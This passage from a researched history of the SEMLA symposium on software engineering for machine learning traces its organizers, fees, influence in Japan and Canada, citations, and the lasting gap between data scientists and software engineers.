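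Some talks stayed close to the founders' original questions. Dalal Alrajeh of Imperial College London argued that many AI systems fail because their designers have not understood what users need, which was the fault in Michigan's unemployment system. She had studied police analysts who used an AI tool to link crimes and found that they considered its predictions selectively and checked them against conventional evidence. Fabian Denner, a fluid dynamics researcher at Polytechnique, described years of writing simulation software in a field where few people have formal training in software engineering. He first tried to build general frameworks for every kind of flow but later settled on smaller, specialized tools. His talk's title, which included the phrase "losing fight against code complexity", recalls the founders' doubts about domain experts' software skills.

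### Khomh and the other organizers

Khomh's role is best documented for 2022 and 2023. According to SEMLA's *Program* (2022), he opened the symposium, joined the first panel and chaired two sessions, including a tutorial on AI quality assurance that he taught with Lei Ma and Houssem Ben Braiek. He also helped close both days. According to SEMLA's *2023 Program* (2023), he opened the symposium again, moderated the second keynote session and sat on a panel about the ethical and legal implications of language models for code. The notices for 2019, 2020 and 2021 do not name the organizers.

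The evidence is weaker after that. The 2024 draft programme also lists Khomh as opening the symposium, but under the heading "SEMLA 2022 Opening Session", so somebody may have copied the line from an old programme. The 2023 programme has the same outdated heading, though Khomh's other roles that year were new. In 2025, Khomh's colleagues sent the invitations. Mohammad Hamdaqa sent the call for participation, and Li (2025) wrote *Invitation to SEMLA 2025* on behalf of the organizers.

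The posted 2026 programme does not mention Khomh. But it also names nobody for the opening session and no chairs for the individual talks, so his absence does not show that he had stepped back. SEMLA's *Steering Committee*, an undated page that was online in March 2026, lists him as chairman and board member. It also lists Zohreh Sharafi as chairman and programme chair. Khomh probably still led SEMLA formally in early 2026 but shared the position.

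Khomh's colleagues did much of the visible work throughout. Hamdaqa ran the poster sessions in 2022 and 2023, was due to share the job with Bentley Oakes in 2024, and chaired several sessions. Maxime Lamothe moderated a 2022 panel on training the next generation of engineers and the 2023 industry panel. In 2026 he moderated the panel on the future of software engineering and gave a keynote on why cities find it hard to digitalize their services. Heng Li and Sharafi also chaired sessions in 2022, and the steering committee page lists Li as a programme chair. Of the five founding organizers, Khomh, Giuliano Antoniol and Jinghui Cheng remained on the board. Marios Fokaefs and Bram Adams are not listed there, although Adams moderated the 2023 panel on which Khomh sat.

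### Fees, sponsors and the SEMTL day

General admission rose from a top price of $100 in 2018 to $150 in 2022 and $250 for the whole event in 2024. Students from outside Polytechnique paid $50 in 2022 and $75 in 2024, while Polytechnique's own students and faculty paid nothing in 2022 and $5.75 in 2024. Li mentioned early-registration discounts for 2025 but did not give the amounts.

SEMLA credited its low fees in 2022 to contributions from Polytechnique's computer and software engineering department and from IVADO, and SEMLA (2024) repeated the acknowledgement. Neither statement gave the amounts. According to the National Bank of Canada's notice on the SEMLA (2024) site, the bank sponsored the 2024 edition through its partnership with IVADO and used the event to recruit. People from the bank had also sat on panels in 2022 and 2023. The 2026 programme does not list sponsors, but Vincent Fortier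 of the software company Databricks gave a talk promoting the company's products.

Since 2025 the third day has included a free meeting of SEMTL, a group of software engineering researchers and practitioners in Montréal. SEMTL existed separately before then and held its sixth meeting in November 2019. Oakes (2025) told participants in *SEMTL Meeting at Polytechnique* that they did not need to register for SEMLA. A week before the meeting, Oakes (2025) sent out the final line-up in *SEMTL Meeting and Tutorials*, with ten short student talks and a keynote by Julien Cohen-Adad on software for medical imaging. Everyone could then attend SEMLA's four tutorials.

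SEMTL (2026) kept the arrangement, with a shared lunch and an invitation to the afternoon tutorials. The meeting lets local students attend part of SEMLA for free, but it also brings in more people from the field that already dominated. None of the seven speakers on the third day in 2026 was a machine learning researcher. Excluding that day raises machine learning's share of speakers from 20 to 28 percent.

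## Traces of influence on research and training

### Khomh and Antoniol in Japan

SEMLA's best-documented influence outside Montréal was in Japan, where Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol presented it less than six months after the first symposium. A Japanese research group, MLSE, had formed because engineers lacked established methods for developing, testing and operating machine learning systems. It invited both men to a seminar in Tokyo on 3 December 2018. Antoniol reported on the first SEMLA, and Khomh spoke about the growth of open-source machine learning software. MLSE introduced both as SEMLA's founders in its announcement, *機械学習とソフトウェア工学セミナー* (2018), which is early evidence from outside Polytechnique that Khomh co-founded the symposium.

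The next day the two men helped run iMLSE, the first International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering, in Nara. Their co-organizers were Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. *Summary of iMLSE-18* (Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues, 2018) describes a small meeting that opened with reports on SEMLA and MLSE. The organizers received three papers and accepted two, one on how additional training affects a neural network and one on keeping a network's outputs within permitted limits. Jianjun Zhao of Kyushu University spoke about testing, and speakers from Fujitsu, Hitachi and a third company described problems from industry. Many in the audience were new to the subject. The organizers concluded that there was "no common consensus" on how engineering a learned system differs from classical software engineering.

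iMLSE's 2018 call for participation, *1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, repeated much of SEMLA's reasoning and both of its examples, Michigan's fraud system and the altered street signs. It added a third, an Uber self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software reportedly treated the detection as a false alarm and did not react immediately. This was a better example than the other two because a real product with a learned component had harmed someone. It also fits the founders' argument about the software around an algorithm, since engineers have to decide how a car should respond to an uncertain detection.

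The Japanese events show that SEMLA's founders took its arguments abroad and helped start another meeting. MLSE already existed when it invited them, so the events do not show that SEMLA created Japanese interest in the subject.

### Berry's specifications for learned programs

Daniel Berry of the University of Waterloo works on requirements engineering, which establishes what software has to do. *Origins of RE for AI* (Berry, 2023) starts with David Parnas's concerns and reproduces five of his slides. The slides have the same title as Parnas's SEMLA talk, are dated in the days before the symposium, and are labelled "Montreal AI". Berry recalls seeing them in 2019, but does not mention SEMLA or claim to have attended the talk.

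In a 2019 seminar, Berry had also asked doctoral students in AI what a specification for an AI system looks like. They listed general qualities such as correctness and robustness. When pressed, one student said that developers revise a system until its error measures are good enough, and admitted that they guess what "good enough" means.

Berry wanted to apply a standard model from requirements engineering:

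D, S ⊢ R

D is knowledge about the world, S is the specification of the software, and R is the set of requirements. The formula means that R follows logically from D and S. In one of Berry's examples, R is that cars on crossing roads do not collide, S is that the traffic lights never show green in both directions at once, and D is that drivers obey the lights and their cars work.

In practice D and R are approximations, because some drivers run red lights. But engineers can make the traffic-light controller follow S exactly. With a learned program, they can only measure by experiment how often its behaviour matches S. Berry therefore argued that logic plays almost no part in validating such a program, and proposed a specification that an experiment can check. It contains measures, the values they must reach, and information about how people will use the program. The required values would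 usually include the scores people achieve on the same task.

For example, suppose a hospital wants a program to flag X-rays that show a fracture, and its radiologists find 90 percent of fractures. The measure could be recall, the share of real fractures that the program flags, and the criterion could be a recall above 90 percent. If the program finds 920 of 1,000 known fractures, its recall is 92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 90.3 to 93.7. The whole interval is above 90, so the program passes. If it had found 92 of 100, the recall would be the same, but the interval would be about 87 to 97, and the hospital could not be confident that the program met the criterion. Knowing how the program will be used helps with trade-offs. If a doctor checks every flagged image, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed fracture may go untreated, so the hospital can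 accept many false alarms to get higher recall.

Berry presented this as an alternative to Parnas's "despair" and to the unrealistic hope of prohibiting AI. That overstates Parnas's position, since he accepted AI where a wrong answer does little harm. Still, Berry's proposal is useful because it gives engineers a specification that a learned program can clearly fail. Its main weakness is that it relies on the test data resembling real use. The street-sign classifier might have met a similar criterion, yet a few stickers made it fail. Parnas wanted engineers to know when their product is untrustworthy, which they cannot learn from an average score.

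Berry's talk is good evidence that material from SEMLA circulated beyond the symposium, as the organizers had hoped, but weaker evidence that SEMLA changed his thinking. He also quoted a letter making a similar complaint, which Parnas published in a computing magazine in August 2019. The seminar seems to have led more directly to his proposal, and he might well have reached it without the slides.

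### Citations of SEMLA and its report

Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 141 studies and used the organizers' 2018 report in two places. The introduction lists SEMLA first among recent events on the subject and attributes two questions to it: how development teams can fit machine learning work into their existing processes, and what new roles, artifacts and activities they need.

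Giray also took from the report the idea that the two communities may be divided because machine learning researchers concentrate on algorithms and their performance, while software engineers concentrate on building and deploying whole systems. This reason differs from Parnas's complaint about closed circles and Andrian Marcus's about academic incentives. It explains less than Marcus's because it leaves open why so few researchers crossed over.

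The report helped at least one researcher, Giray, to frame the field in his review, though the review's main findings came from his own search of the literature. Testing was by far the most popular topic, but even there engineers had only prototypes and proposals with weak experimental support.

Another survey, *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021), cites the report for the point that AI-based systems infer their behaviour from data, which many other publications could have supported. But it cites Microsoft's study of its own teams for the need to combine data scientists and software engineers in one team, a point much closer to SEMLA's purpose.

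The most direct credit to the symposium itself comes from Hassan, Oliva and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)*, proposes a style of development in which a programmer explains in conversation what the software should do and an AI system writes the code. They list SEMLA 2023 and 2024 among several events where discussions with academic and industry leaders informed this vision. They also drew on published literature, meetings with customers and their own developers, their own engineering experience, and work with more than 40 companies.

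Here the researchers acknowledge that conversations at SEMLA contributed to their work, which a citation of the 2018 report would not show, but they do not attribute any particular idea to SEMLA. The first author, Ahmed Hassan of Queen's University, had spoken at SEMLA 2023. In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan (2025) later divided the field into software engineering for humans and software engineering for agents, but the latest known citation of SEMLA is from 2024.

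### Chairs, grants and courses in Canada

Khomh's research funding after the first symposium closely matched SEMLA's subject:

| Year | Chair, grant or award | Amount | Khomh's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FRQ-IVADO research chair | $100,000 a year for five years | Chairholder |
| 2021 | SE4AI training programme | Up to $1.65 million over six years | Co-applicant |
| 2021 | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Five years, amount not stated | Chairholder |
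| 2023 | Arthur B. McDonald Fellowship | $250,000 over two years | Recipient |
| 2024 | Canada Research Chair, Tier 1 | Not stated | Chairholder |

The 2019 chair has the closest connection. IVADO and Quebec's public research fund, the FRQ, created it for work on the quality of machine learning software. Half the money was for students and postdoctoral researchers from underrepresented groups, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Appointments to three FRQ-IVADO research chairs for diversity and equity* (2019). The chair's research programme, Polytechnique Montréal's *FRQ-IVADO Chair on Software Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Applications*, uses the Michigan and Uber examples and the same contrast between written and inferred rules as the iMLSE call. It attributes a "deadly incident" to the Michigan system, probably because somebody merged the two examples.

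Khomh therefore kept using arguments he and his colleagues had developed for SEMLA and iMLSE. IVADO had also supported SEMLA, but neither Polytechnique page mentions the symposium, so they do not show that it helped him win the chair. The same is true of Education News Canada's announcement of his Canada CIFAR AI Chair, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In it, Khomh described tools for finding failures in AI systems and suggesting corrections, with the eventual aim of letting government agencies certify AI for aircraft.

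In December 2018, Houssem Ben Braiek and Khomh released a review of methods for testing machine learning programs. According to Giray, it covered 37 papers and identified the main challenges, existing solutions and remaining gaps. The review overlapped with SEMLA's agenda, since testing was one of the four challenges in the symposium's report and the organizers had promised to define open research problems. Ben Braiek later worked under the 2019 chair and taught a SEMLA tutorial with Khomh. But such a review takes months, so the work may have begun before the symposium, and Khomh's interest in testing may explain both the review and the topic's inclusion in SEMLA's report. Giray lists several other reviews of the subject from the following two years, including one of 138 papers.

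SE4AI trains students to develop, deploy and maintain AI-based software. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) funds it through its CREATE programme. Khomh's biography at Mila describes him as a co-founder. However, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *NSERC CREATE program* (2021), Emad Shihab of Concordia University leads SE4AI and Khomh was a co-applicant. Queen's University and the University of Alberta are the other partners.

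In *A Training Program Considering Technical, Social, and Professional Aspects* (2024), Abdellatif, Ghiasi and colleagues expected the SE4AI programme to train about 70 people in six years. Trainees take one course on engineering AI-based systems, from requirements to maintenance, and another on social questions such as human rights and discrimination. They also complete at least two short modules on professional skills, such as technical writing or starting a business. Nine of the first 18 trainees answered a survey. All nine recommended the programme, seven of them strongly, and some wanted more practical work and more contact with industry. This small survey does not show whether the trainees became better engineers.

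The programme closely fits the founders' call for broader, multidisciplinary training. Yet neither Polytechnique's notice nor the article by Abdellatif and colleagues mentions SEMLA, and none of the article's authors worked at Polytechnique. Some people took part in both initiatives. Shihab joined a 2022 SEMLA panel on training the next generation of engineers, and Tanja Tajmel, who co-wrote the article, spoke at SEMLA in 2026. Both appearances came after SE4AI had started, so they cannot have inspired it.

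Université du Québec à Montréal, which is not one of SE4AI's four partners, offered a course in 2024 that it described as originally based on the SE4AI programme (UQAM, 2024). The model was probably a Concordia course that has slides and other materials online. Teaching material clearly spread from one university to another here, but the documents trace it back only as far as SE4AI.

Students also gained experience by presenting their work at SEMLA. At SEMLA (2023), participants from Polytechnique presented posters on bugs in machine learning systems and on the errors developers report when using them. Khomh and Antoniol supervised Hamidi's master's thesis, *Machine Learning Engineering* (2021), on the challenges and practices of building such systems. They could have supervised the same research without the symposium.

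### Parallel work elsewhere

Giray found that research on engineering machine learning systems increased from 2018 onwards. SEMLA started that year, but the timing is only weak evidence that it contributed to the increase, because other groups were already working on the same problems. The MASES workshop had a similar two-way agenda in 2018. The development teams in Microsoft's 2019 study were already building AI applications and had run into these problems in their own work.

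Teaching also developed in parallel. *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a course that Christian Kästner and Eunsuk Kang created at Carnegie Mellon University to teach software engineering to students with a machine learning background. The course already existed when Kästner gave a SEMLA webinar in June 2020, so in this case SEMLA brought an idea from elsewhere to a new audience.

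Larger international meetings followed. The WAIN workshop on AI engineering began in 2021 and grew into a full conference, CAIN, the next year. *How Do Communities of ML-Enabled Systems Smell?* (2025), a study of social problems in machine learning projects, cites papers from the first and third CAIN conferences. Workshops on generative AI at the main software engineering conferences became clearly more common between 2024 and 2025, according to *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products* (2025).

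The simplest explanation for this activity is that companies began putting machine learning into ordinary products, and engineers in many places ran into the same problems at about the same time. SEMLA may have sped up work in Montréal, where it held an annual meeting with low fees, but the field would almost certainly have grown without it. Showing a larger influence would require evidence such as a research project that began at the symposium, or participants' accounts of how a talk changed their plans.

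### Whether the rift narrowed

Companies still had trouble combining the two kinds of expertise in the early 2020s. In 2022, Nadia Nahar and colleagues reported poor communication, missing documentation, unclear processes and too little respect for engineering work. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023), Mailach and Siegmund found similar problems in 73 recorded talks (about 66 hours of video) from an online community of practitioners. The recordings date from April 2020 to May 2022, before the spread of AI agents.

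One speaker described handing a finished model to another team. The other team needed the right version of the code and the right model weights, the numbers learned in training. Getting the model to run took weeks of meetings and emails, and every new version meant starting again. Sometimes the engineers had to rewrite the whole model for the product and then check that it still behaved like the original. Data scientists and software engineers complained about each other, usually because neither group understood the other's work.

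Mailach and Siegmund identified 17 recurring problems of this kind and traced many of them to management failings such as missing guidelines and poor communication between managers and developers. If they are right, the better training and tools that SEMLA's founders had proposed would help only partly, because tools ease the symptoms without changing the organization. Their evidence comes mostly from managers and other senior staff, and they chose recordings that discussed teams, so it shows what can go wrong without establishing how common these problems are.

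The gap in training seems to remain. According to *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026), undergraduate software engineering courses still do not systematically prepare students to build and maintain software with learned components. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study of communication and collaboration in the semiconductor industry, cites earlier findings that data scientists and machine learning engineers often work with different assumptions, priorities and terms.

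AI agents may have changed the problem. A team that rents a ready-made language model does not need a colleague to hand over the weights, which removes one common source of conflict. The team still has to decide what the system should do and test its behavior, and may have nobody who understands how the model learned. There is little evidence about how this works in practice. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that the existing interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents.

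Khomh's own work did extend from software engineering into machine learning. SEMLA's organizers' page did not list machine learning among his interests in 2018, but by 2024 he had co-written papers for the machine learning conferences ICLR and AISTATS and for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds one of his chairs. Publishing there addresses one of Marcus's concerns, that the two fields recognize different kinds of work. Ulrich Aïvodji, a co-author of the ICLR paper, spoke about the risks of explainable AI at SEMLA 2022. The paper appeared the following year, but the collaboration probably began before the talk, because conferences take submissions months ahead. Khomh could also have worked with machine learning researchers in his own department, including Christopher Pal and Sarath Chandar, without a symposium.
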